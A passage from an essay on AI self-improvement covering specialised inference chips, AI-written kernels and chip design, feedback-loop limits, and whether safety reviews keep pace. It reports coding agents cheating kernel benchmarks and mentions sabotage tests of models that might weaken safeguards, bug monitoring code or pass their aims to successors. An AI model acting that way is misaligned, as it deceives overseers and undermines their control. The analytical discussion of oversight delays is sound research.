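Cost reduces the advantage further. Liu and colleagues put the initial design and tooling at $184 million and each new set of weights at $44.3 million. Over three years, the system does 12.7 times as much work per dollar as H100s if the model is never updated, and 8.6 times as much if the owner updates it once a year.

Jalapeño's results also depend on the measure used. On DeepSeek R1, it did 1.7 times as much work per watt as the GPU when both ran at peak throughput. When both had to give each user 169 tokens per second, the GPU's top speed, Jalapeño did 104 times as much work per watt, because the GPU could reach that speed only by serving very few users. A gain of 100 or 1,000 times is therefore plausible for very fast responses, but the evidence favours 10 times or less for the total work a laboratory can afford.

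### Whether research keeps needing the same calculation

AI workloads can change quickly. Recurrent networks made up 29% of the work on Google's TPUs in July 2016 but only 2% in October 2022, when transformers, which did not exist in 2016, made up 57%. The 2016 figure is for inference and the 2022 figures are for training, so they are not strictly comparable, but Jouppi and colleagues concluded that special circuits for recurrent networks would have been of little use. Google began designing its fourth TPU two years before the GPT-3 paper set off the enthusiasm for large language models, but the chip suited those models very well because they too consist mostly of matrix multiplication.

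A more narrowly specialised chip can usually provide a larger gain, but for a shorter time. Matrix multiplication has remained central to neural networks through several changes of design, whereas a particular type of network may stay in use for only a few years and a particular model for only a few months.

Matrix multiplication may have stayed in use for so long partly because it suits the hardware. Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were bad at large matrix multiplications, and deep networks succeeded only decades later, after people repurposed GPUs from video games. In the same way, other good ideas may be failing now because they do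 not suit GPUs and TPUs.

Hooker suggests that hardware may have held back the capsule network, an image recognition method meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing one token after another. Chips built for today's transformers could make it look worse than it is. This can lead to lock-in, where chip designers build for the most popular method, making it cheaper to use and more popular, and so have more reason to build for it again. Nobody knows how much this has slowed progress, because there is no record of how the neglected ideas would have performed on hardware that suited them. Lock-in can also help for a while by concentrating effort on ideas that researchers can test immediately.

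Specialised chips could mislead a self-improving system about which training methods are better. Suppose that a specialised chip runs the current training method twice as fast as a flexible chip. An AI researcher then invents a method that needs ten times fewer operations, but the specialised chip performs these operations at only a twentieth of its usual speed, while the flexible chip runs them as fast as the old ones. The new method would take a tenth as long as the current one on the flexible chip but twice as long on the specialised chip, so a system that tested it only on the specialised chip could wrongly reject it.

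| | Current method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised chip | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Flexible chip | 2 hours | 12 minutes |

On the specialised chip, the new method takes twice as long as the current one, so a program that keeps whatever trains fastest would reject it. Karpathy's agent chose its changes to Nanochat in roughly this way. On the flexible chip, the new method is ten times as fast as the current one, and five times as fast as the current one is on the specialised chip.

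The result would be different if the specialised chip had started out 20 times as fast as the flexible one. The flexible chip would then need 20 hours for the current method and two for the new one. The laboratory would be right to stay with the current method on the specialised chip, which would take one hour. In this example, lock-in does harm only if the new method's gain is larger than the specialised chip's original advantage. If that chip is about twice as fast, a moderately good new method is enough for lock-in to do harm. A careful researcher could also notice what the laboratory was missing by counting operations instead of hours.

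Even if the calculations stay the same, their proportions can change. A language model first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer, which depends more on memory speed. Some companies use separate groups of chips for the two stages. Suppose a laboratory divides 100 chips equally between reading and writing, and each chip is 1.3 times as fast at its own job as a general-purpose chip. If the work also divides equally, the laboratory gets the output of 130 general-purpose chips. If writing grows to three quarters of the work, the 50 writing chips limit the output to that of 87 general-purpose chips (50 × 1.3 ÷ 0.75). OpenAI avoided this with Jalapeño by using one kind of chip for both stages. Shan and colleagues explain that the balance between reading and writing shifted significantly as models learned to reason and then to work as agents.

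### Whether the chip arrives in time

Hooker estimated that a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million to develop, and reported that it is economically viable only if people use it for more than three years. Google took 15 months to get the first TPU from design into its data centres. *Defying Moore* gives about 18 months as a typical development time.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip may have been designed in record time. OpenAI (2026) said that it took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, partly because its own models helped. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from hiring the first staff to tape-out. Tape-out was in November 2025, but OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems by the end of 2026. Most of the planned production is for late 2027, about three and a half years after the project began.

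If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, it increases about 47-fold in three and a half years. Jalapeño can use most of these gains because new models still rely on matrix multiplication. Each new family of models needs its own low-level code, but AI now writes much of it. Within two months, OpenAI had three models running well that were not in its original plan.

A chip with a model built into it can't benefit from later improvements. Suppose that such a chip does ten times as much work per dollar as a GPU running the same model, and that better software each year lets GPUs provide the same capability for a third of the cost. The GPUs catch up after:

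ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

If software progress becomes twice as fast and the cost falls ninefold a year, general-purpose chips catch up with specialised ones in just over a year. Making and installing the specialised chips would take up some of that time. Faster self-improvement therefore shortens the useful life of the most specialised hardware, and AI-assisted chip design has to speed up just as much to compensate.

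The startup Taalas has made this delay much shorter. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the more than 100 layers in Taalas's chips change from one model to the next, and that Taalas can have a new design ready for the factory in about two months. That might be quick enough for a model a company plans to use for a year, but it is far too slow for experiments.

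### The speed of one chain of thought

More efficient chips can speed up research done by AI systems in two ways. They can increase total throughput, which lets a laboratory run more AI researchers at once, or they can make each chain of thought faster. Adding AI researchers brings diminishing returns and can't help much with problems whose steps depend on one another. A faster chain of thought avoids both difficulties.

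Specialisation has recently increased the speed of a single chain more than it has increased throughput. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño is about four times as fast as Nvidia's chips for one user, but does only 1.7 times as much work per watt at peak throughput. GPUs lose time starting each piece of work, synchronising their cores and moving data through several layers of memory. They can hide these delays only when they serve many users. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to reduce the delays themselves.

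Other companies have gone further. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate, with 44 gigabytes of memory next to the arithmetic units. Taalas's HC1 is a fixed-function chip that runs only Llama 3.1 8B. AI Central's *Hardwired* gives speeds for both. The table shows how long a 100,000-token chain of thought would take at a constant speed.

| Model | Chip | Tokens per second for one user | Time for 100,000 tokens |
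|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Nvidia GB300 | 169 | 10 minutes |
| DeepSeek R1 | Jalapeño | 700 | 2.4 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia H200 | about 230 | 7 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cerebras | 1,900 | 53 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | 6 seconds |

The fastest chip, Taalas's first, runs Llama 3.1 8B, which is much too weak to do AI research. That model has 8 billion weights, compared with about 670 billion for DeepSeek R1 and a trillion for Kimi K2.5. Taalas's second chip is for models of only about 20 billion weights. Liu and colleagues' design would hold a larger model, but it exists only as a layout. Cerebras's chip is also fast and is more flexible than Taalas's, since it can run any compatible model and can also train models.

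The big GPU makers expect a market for fast inference. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to license technology from the chip startup Groq, reportedly for $20 billion, and used it in a dedicated inference chip that it unveiled three months later. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas, and it plans to use Taalas's chips alongside GPUs. In such a system, a fast chip could handle simple, repetitive steps while the GPUs run a stronger model.

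### How much of the research cycle gets faster

Thinking is only part of research. Suppose that one research cycle takes ten days. AI agents spend six of them reasoning and writing code, and the other four go on training runs and human review. A chip that makes the agents five times as fast reduces their six days to 1.2, so the whole cycle takes 5.2 days and is about 1.9 times as fast. In general, if a chip makes a share p of the cycle k times as fast, Amdahl's law gives:

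speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/k] = 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/5) ≈ 1.9

Even if the agents were infinitely fast, the other work would still take four days, so the cycle could be at most 2.5 times as fast as the original ten-day one. Making the agents another five times as fast would shorten the cycle from 5.2 days to 4.2, a speed gain of only about 23%. A chip that also sped up training would help much more. If training runs take up three of the other four days, making them five times as fast would cut the 5.2-day cycle to 2.8 days, about 3.6 times as fast as the original.

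Jalapeño can't handle training because OpenAI did not design it for that, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes. TPUs can handle both training and inference. Amdahl's law assumes that the agents do the same amount of thinking as before. If they used their extra speed to plan better experiments, the laboratory might need fewer training runs and gain more than the law predicts.

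The benefit of a faster chip also depends on whether compute is the bottleneck. If chips only run AI researchers, a chip k times as fast can run k times as many, which speeds up research by a factor of k^λ, as in the growth model for a fixed stock of chips. If experiments are the bottleneck, a chip that runs k times as many experiments can speed up research by up to a factor of k. With λ at 0.5, a chip five times as fast speeds up research 2.2-fold in the first case and up to fivefold in the second. Specialised chips that can run experiments are therefore most valuable when compute is scarce, provided they suit the ideas researchers want to test.

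Inference chips can help with experiments indirectly, by freeing other chips to run them. Suppose that a laboratory has enough electricity for 100 GPUs and uses half to run AI researchers and half for experiments. If it moves the AI researchers to chips that do 1.7 times as much work per watt, they need only as much power as 29 GPUs. The laboratory can then run 71 GPUs for experiments instead of 50, about 40% more. With inference chips five times as efficient as GPUs, it could run 90, but no efficiency gain in inference chips could take it past 100. Electricity is a realistic limit here, since Shan and colleagues report that power constrains OpenAI more than money or floor space does.

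A specialised chip is likely to speed up self-improvement if it does a common calculation that will still be in use when the chip is ready, and if the speed of that calculation is limiting research. It slows self-improvement if it takes money or power away from flexible chips that researchers need more. If the same laboratory used 90% of its power for inference chips like Jalapeño, it would have about three times as much inference compute as before, but only 10 GPUs for experiments instead of 50. If experiments were the bottleneck, research could become up to five times slower.

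OpenAI plans to use both specialised and general-purpose chips. Richard Ho told Axios that the company also needs chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, and it plans to keep using Nvidia's for both training and inference. Software is harder to write for a mix of chips, but the mix lets a laboratory test unusual ideas on flexible chips and move the successful ones to specialised chips once those ideas seem likely to stay in use.

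## What happens when AI improves the chips and low-level code it runs on

AI helped design the Jalapeño chip and write its code, so a self-improving system can work on its own hardware as well as its software. Hardware improvements take much longer to arrive than software improvements because new chips must be manufactured.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides AI's effect on its own development into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and everything else that isn't hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC (which makes Nvidia's chips) and ASML (which makes the machines that print circuits on them), so existing factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also build the factories, run them and mine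 the raw materials.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about three months to train a new model | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make the chips | about 65% | about 6 |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% | about 5 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the estimate in the last column means that software could multiply effective compute by about a trillion before reaching physical limits. The chances apply once AI does all the work in a loop, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

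The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. The estimate for software rests on Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research. For chips, each doubling of total spending on hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. The true return is lower because AI would supply only the thinking, not the laboratory equipment, and because chips are now closer to their limits. Forethought still expects it to stay above one. The case for production is the simplest. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which already reaches the tipping point, and any improvement in the robots would push production past it.

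The loops also reinforce one another. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. It expects AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip research depends on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists at other companies pass on through apprenticeship.

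An accelerating loop can still be slow for a long time. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year with current physical technology and plentiful AI labour. The production loop's five orders of magnitude of room to grow is about 17 doublings, which would take about 17 years at that rate, unless the robots improved. Forethought points out that fruit fly populations can double in days, so biology already produces computing hardware, in the form of brains, that fast. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and chips that can may take longer to grow or build.

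### Where the limits come from

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, explains the figures in the last column. Its software estimate starts from the human brain, which does about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. If developers need 10²⁹ FLOP to train an AI system as good as a top human expert, matching the brain's learning efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude. Better teaching material and better algorithms than the brain's might add another 4 to 12, for a total of 9 to 17. The 12 in the table is a round figure within this range.

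The 10²⁹ FLOP figure is a guess about the future, about 200 times the size of Grok 4's training run. If 10²⁷ FLOP were enough, the first such system would already be 100 times more efficient, so two of the orders of magnitude of possible improvement would disappear.

The chip technology figure comes from physics. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, which works out at 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and gives back one, so it erases at least eight bits, which Davidson and colleagues round up to ten. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10¹³ operations per joule:

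3 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule at the limit
3 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹³ = 3 × 10⁶, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude

Most of that room for improvement lies beyond any chip that factories now know how to make. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, found that today's type of chip could improve a further 50- to 1,000-fold. Davidson and colleagues use a figure of 200, or about two orders of magnitude. The other four orders of magnitude would need a different technology. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might allow even more improvement.

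Energy limits how far chip production can grow. AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps grow 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could multiply the total energy supply by about 3,000, for a combined increase of about 300,000-fold. This limit is very generous, because world energy use is roughly 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times as much would take something like two thirds of the sunlight that reaches the ground. People would presumably want some of that sunlight for other uses long before production reached the limit.

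### Kernels

Low-level code falls between the software loop and the chip technology loop. A kernel is the program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a particular chip. A better kernel has much the same effect as a faster chip, but it takes days or weeks to write and needs no factory. However, the possible speedup has a low limit. If a kernel already uses 50% of what the chip can do, no amount of intelligence will make it more than twice as fast.

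Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve writes many versions of a program, tests them automatically and creates new versions from the best. The company's 2025 white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, describes using the agent to speed up a kernel used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models. The agent searched for a better rule for dividing large matrices into pieces that suit a TPU. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the agent's rule than with the one experts had designed, and finding the rule took days of automated tests instead of months of engineering.

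AlphaEvolve made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%. A 23% speedup reduces a kernel's running time by about 19% (1 − 1/1.23), so the kernel must have accounted for roughly 5% of training time (0.01 ÷ 0.19). Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take about 70 successive improvements of 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32% for a model that Google runs on GPUs, and a scheduling rule it wrote recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but each adds only a little to the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

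Agents in late 2026 do much better on code that experts have not already polished. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, describe an Amazon system in which over a thousand sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 ran at once. They tested it on a set of 235 problems that Nvidia took from real AI models, to run on its B200 chip. The agents started without any example kernels and wrote a correct one for every problem. On the 209 problems with public rankings, their kernels were 4.4 times as fast as Nvidia's baseline. Nvidia also estimates how fast a perfect kernel would be, so it is possible to work out roughly how much room is left:

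| Type of problem | AI's kernels, relative to baseline | Perfect kernel, relative to baseline | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 4.0 times as fast | about 10 times | about 2.5 times |
| Several operations combined | 3.6 times | about 10 times | about 2.8 times |
| Low-precision arithmetic | 9.2 times | about 38 times | about 4.1 times |

The most the agents can gain therefore depends on the code they start from. Nvidia's baseline ran at around a tenth of the chip's limit or less, which left far more room for improvement than a company would find in its own most important kernels. Qu and colleagues expect a smaller improvement when they put their kernels into a complete system for running models, because such systems already use well-tuned code. In each group of problems, at least 73% of the improvement in the average score came in the first 15% of the run.

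The project ran into a small version of the experiment bottleneck. At first its GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time, even with agents queuing for them, because each agent kept its GPU locked while its code compiled. Moving compilation out of the queue, along with a few other fixes, let the same GPUs test 3.6 times as many kernels per hour. Qu and colleagues conclude that the number of reliable measurements limits such a search more than the number of agents does, though they haven't tested this by varying how many agents they run. Their conclusion fits the argument that extra AI researchers add little without experiments. However, the project also shows that better organisation can more than triple the number of experiments without adding chips.

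Kernels that score as fast can also be incorrect, or their scores can come from cheating. Qu and colleagues caught their agents breaking the rules, for example by writing kernels that ran timing tests while the benchmark was timing them. In Nvidia's own trials of the benchmark, 14.5% of submissions involved cheating. When other researchers re-tested an earlier benchmark more strictly, the best model's result fell from 1.43 times the original speed to 0.88 times. The Amazon system's kernels typically have about 7,000 lines, and agents write them faster than people can check them, so a laboratory that wants the speed has to rely on automatic tests.

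### AI in chip design

Designing a chip takes several stages. Engineers use a hardware language to describe what each circuit should do, and software converts the description into logic gates. The engineers then arrange the parts on the chip, connect them and check that the design works before it goes to the factory. Most well-documented AI contributions concern a single stage.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its agent AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from one arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. According to the white paper, ordinary design software also caught this waste at a later stage. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the agent a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It also said that one of the agent's circuit designs, possibly the one announced in 2025, had gone into the silicon,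 but did not say how much of the chip the agent had worked on or how much faster the chip would be.

Google's older system, AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to arrange the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory arrays. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that AlphaChip supplied 10 layouts for one TPU, 15 for the next and 25 for a third, and that it beat human experts by a wider margin each time.

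Researchers have long and bitterly disputed whether AlphaChip is better than older methods. An early test by academic critics found that it wasn't. Goldie and colleagues replied that the critics had skipped the pre-training AlphaChip learns from, used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too soon, and tested it on outdated kinds of chip. *Nature*, which published the original paper in 2021, investigated and let it stand with an addendum.

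The critics then repeated the work. The latest version of their study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), uses Google's own pre-trained model, about ten times as many programs to collect experience, longer training and newer chip technology. It compares AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Annealing got the better overall score in six of nine cases and shorter wiring in seven, while AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in six. On one design, AlphaChip used the equivalent of 21,507 CPU hours and annealing used 896. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases on the larger designs.

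This answers most of Google's objections, and the public evidence now favours the critics. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) also describes AlphaChip as inefficient at learning from its attempts. But Google's best evidence concerns confidential TPU designs, where pre-training on many similar blocks may help in a way that outsiders can't reproduce.

Who is right hardly matters for self-improvement, because even instant placement would only slightly shorten a chip's development time of about 18 months. The human experts in the critics' study needed less than 12 hours for each design, although engineers on a real project may have to redo a layout many times.

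Newer agents reach further into the process. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, notes that Synopsys, which sells chip design software, reported up to a 50-fold speed-up in getting from a specification to a checked circuit description. Suppose that this stage takes a fifth of an 18-month project. Making it 50 times as fast would shorten the project to 14.5 months:

18 × (0.8 + 0.2/50) ≈ 14.5

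Wang warns that such figures describe selected tasks and do not show an equal reduction in the time to deliver a chip. Checking the design takes up much of that time and often misses mistakes. In a 2024 industry survey, only 14% of projects produced a chip that worked properly the first time it was manufactured, and 75% finished late. An AI system that found more mistakes before manufacturing could therefore save more time than one that designed circuits faster.

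Jalapeño's quick design is the clearest sign that AI can shorten the design process as a whole, although OpenAI has not said how much of the time saved was due to its models. Interviewees in Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) guessed that an AI chip designer that thinks 100 times as fast as a person would increase computing power per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times in a year. A perfect GPU design might increase it by 10 to 100 times or more, but the results for specialised chips so far make the lower end of that range more plausible.

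### Generation time and Solomonoff's four years

A better chip design helps AI research only once the chips are made and AI systems run on them. Ord calls the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle its generation time, which is different from its doubling time. A loop that quadruples efficiency every two years has the same doubling time as one that doubles it every year, but its generation time is twice as long.

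Ord illustrates why this matters with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that AI then takes over their work. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes half a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on. The total is:

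2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so by then the model predicts infinitely fast computers.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the researchers' speed does not have to double with each generation of computers for the total time to be finite. If the nth generation takes 2/n² years, because their speed grows with the square of n, infinitely many generations take about 3.3 years in total. If it takes 2/n years, because their speed grows only in proportion to n, the total grows without limit. The first ten generations take about six years, and the first thousand take about 15.

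### Ord's theorem

Ord's result, from August 2026, applies the same reasoning to any loop that improves AI in separate steps:

1. Each trip around the loop produces a finite improvement.
2. If a trip can't be shorter than some minimum time, only a finite number of trips fit in before any given date. The total improvement by that date is therefore finite, however large each step is.
3. To reach infinity by some date, infinitely many trips must fit in before it. Their lengths have to shrink towards zero fast enough to add up to a finite time, as they do in Solomonoff's example.
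4. If they do, the improvements themselves don't have to grow. They can even get smaller, as long as their total has no upper limit.

Many economic models of self-improvement leave out the time the loop takes because they treat progress as continuous. In those models, growth that stays faster than exponential usually reaches infinity in a finite time, but in Ord's version it usually doesn't.

Two of Ord's examples, with some numbers added, show why the theorem isn't reassuring. In the first loop, the trips take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, and each trip multiplies capability A by 2^A. Capability never becomes infinite in finite time, but if it starts at 1, it passes 10⁶⁰⁰ after four trips, in just over two years. In the second loop, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability does reach infinity after about 100 years, but it rises by only 69 in the first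 50.

Knowing whether growth is finite or infinite therefore helps little in predicting how much change people would face in the next few years. For example, Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, since falling generation times may be a better warning than a few months of rising growth rates.

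### What manufacturing leaves possible

Chips can't follow Solomonoff's schedule because a factory needs time to make them, as with Jalapeño. Suppose a chip takes 9 months to design and 12 months to make and install, and each generation is twice as fast as the last. The table shows what happens over ten years if AI also halves the design time with each generation.

| | Generations in ten years | Gain in speed |
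|---|---|---|
| Design time stays at nine months | 5 | 32-fold |
| Design time halves each generation | 8 | 256-fold |
| Design takes no time at all | 10 | 1,024-fold |
| Design and manufacturing times both halve | no limit, after 3.5 years | no limit |

AI designers multiply the gain from the same factories by eight, but they can't cut the generation time below 12 months. If the extra speed had to come from energy efficiency, the 256-fold gain would also slightly exceed the 200-fold improvement that Davidson and colleagues allow for today's type of chip.

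Growth with a fixed generation time can still be extremely fast if each improvement is bigger than the last. Suppose a new generation arrives every year and adds A² to capability A. Starting from 1, five generations give 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million. The theorem allows this five-year gain, which is about as large as the whole distance to Landauer's limit. But research may not be able to produce such improvements, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

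The 12 months could also shrink. AI might find faster ways to equip factories or to move chips through them, and changes that use existing machines would arrive sooner than those that need new ones from ASML. Ord doubts only that any of these times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

The software loop can be much shorter than the chip loop. If a training run takes three months, four can finish in the year it takes to manufacture one generation of chips, and fine-tuning or improving tools can take days. If each training run doubled efficiency, the gain would be 16-fold in a year. Chips designed at the start of that year might no longer suit the models, and a safety review would have at most three months. Ord thinks the growth rate could rise while AI shortens the loop, then settle at a fast but steady exponential once the loop is as short as it can be. Efficiency would eventually level off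 as it approached its limits.

How much the slower loops matter depends on when software progress levels off. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then stalls, so further progress has to wait for new chips and factories. In another, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI is capable enough to shorten the delays in chipmaking before software slows down.

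## How the pace of improvement affects the chance to catch failures

A safety review that takes three months is quick if a laboratory builds one new model a year. If the laboratory builds one every six weeks, it has finished two more by the time the reviewers are done. The argument that faster self-improvement is less safe starts from this mismatch:

1. Finding and fixing a failure takes calendar time. People have to run tests, argue about the results and sometimes change the law.
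2. Self-improvement speeds up AI capabilities more than it speeds up this work.
3. Faster improvement makes each new model a larger step up from the last, so people see fewer moderately dangerous models before they meet a very dangerous one.
4. A flaw in one system can pass to the systems it helps build.
5. Faster self-improvement therefore makes it more likely that a serious failure happens before anyone can prevent it.

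Ord gives most of these reasons in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and adds that the leading laboratory would pull further ahead. At twice the pace, a rival three months behind would lack progress that used to take six months. He thinks the dangers might justify limiting how much capability can rise in a month, or requiring pauses when models reach certain levels.

### When all research speeds up equally

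For the second premise, Ord cites Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who are more hopeful than the premise suggests. They argue that people can partly choose which uses of AI arrive first, and that even a small speed-up could matter if it means a protective capability arrives before a dangerous one.

Suppose human researchers would need 24 months to develop a dangerous capability and 20 months to prepare a safeguard against it. Of those 20 months, 14 are research and 6 are work that AI can't speed up, such as watching how people use a released model and getting governments to agree on a rule. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up the capability research and the safeguard research by the same factor.

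| Speed-up of research | Dangerous capability | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 20 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 13 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 9.5 months |

At the human pace, the safeguard is ready before the capability it is meant for, but at twice that pace it is ready too late, even though AI speeds up safety and capability research equally. So the first premise can support the conclusion even if the second is false. If capability research became twice as fast, safety research would have to become 2.3 times as fast to finish in time, a speed-up about 17% larger. If capability research became four times as fast, no speed-up of safety research would be enough, because the six months of work that research speed can't shorten would take up all the available time.

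Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend three groups of tools, two of which would shorten those fixed months. One of these two helps people understand a fast-changing situation, and the other helps them reach agreements, for example through automated negotiation between laboratories or countries. The third group includes automated safety research, which they think could turn an impossible task into a question of "devoting enough compute to it".

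Institutions do adapt to some extent. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, first came out in January 2025 as a yearly publication, but by October its writers had issued an extra update. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that between January and August, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

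### METR's review at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic took 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published it a week later, as Infobae reported. Anthropic finished training one internal model in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express. The study therefore took about as long as Anthropic took to finish two models.

No dangerous model went undetected as a result. METR was measuring the pace of progress rather than approving individual models, and it had benchmark scores for both new models before it finished. The dates also don't show Anthropic's generation time, because the company may train several models in parallel and the later model may build little on the earlier one.

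METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review published on the same day, is a clearer case of delay. It covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the models' catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after 15 July. Benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, so 113 days now bring as much progress as about seven months did then.

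Anthropic caused part of that delay, because METR could not review the risk report until the company wrote it in August. The previous round was also slow, with METR publishing its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, a finding that is most useful while the company can still act on it.

Such a delay matters more when progress is fast, because the newest model is then further ahead of the one under review in capability, and when generations are short, because the reviewed model may already have influenced more successors. A 78-day review covers about a fifth of a generation if each generation takes a year, nearly two generations if each takes six weeks, and about 11 if each takes a week.

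Reviewers could save time by staying inside the company instead of starting from outside for each review. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings. The arrangement should shorten the wait for data, but not necessarily the time needed to interpret it or agree on a response.

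### Larger steps and inherited flaws

The third premise, about larger steps between models, doesn't follow from a faster pace alone, because the size of a step is the pace multiplied by the time between models. If progress becomes twice as fast and a laboratory releases models twice as often, each step stays the same size. People would still see every intermediate model but have half as long to learn from each one.

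Laboratory staff could see AI improve in small steps while the public sees only large jumps, so the public may miss warnings that the staff can see. Anthropic finished three internal models between July and October, before outsiders could use any of them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at the scores of Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace has hardly changed. According to ETV Bharat, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

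Failures in weaker models can be valuable warnings. After AI agents hacked real systems in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. The incidents started this debate while the models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Much more capable agents might have done far more damage the first time. But people need time to act on a warning, and Anthropic finished training another model in September or October while the debate continued.

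The fourth premise covers both accidents and sabotage. An AI system that prepares training data can unintentionally pass on its own mistakes. It could also deliberately pass on its aims to its successors, which Ord considers a danger of self-improvement in its own right. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested three of Anthropic's 2025 models for sabotage in simulations where the model works as a research assistant at an AI laboratory. Such an assistant could weaken a safeguard or put a subtle bug into the software that monitors later systems.

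If developers take six months to discover a flaw and each generation takes six weeks, the flaw may have reached four successors before they find it. They would then have to work out which successors have it and how far back to go for a clean starting point. Successors can also inherit good behaviour, and a well-behaved system could repair flaws in later ones, so inheritance makes it more important to get early systems right.

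### How much AI speeds up safety research

The best evidence against the second premise comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

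For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions, and they did not know that the researchers would also use another benchmark. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

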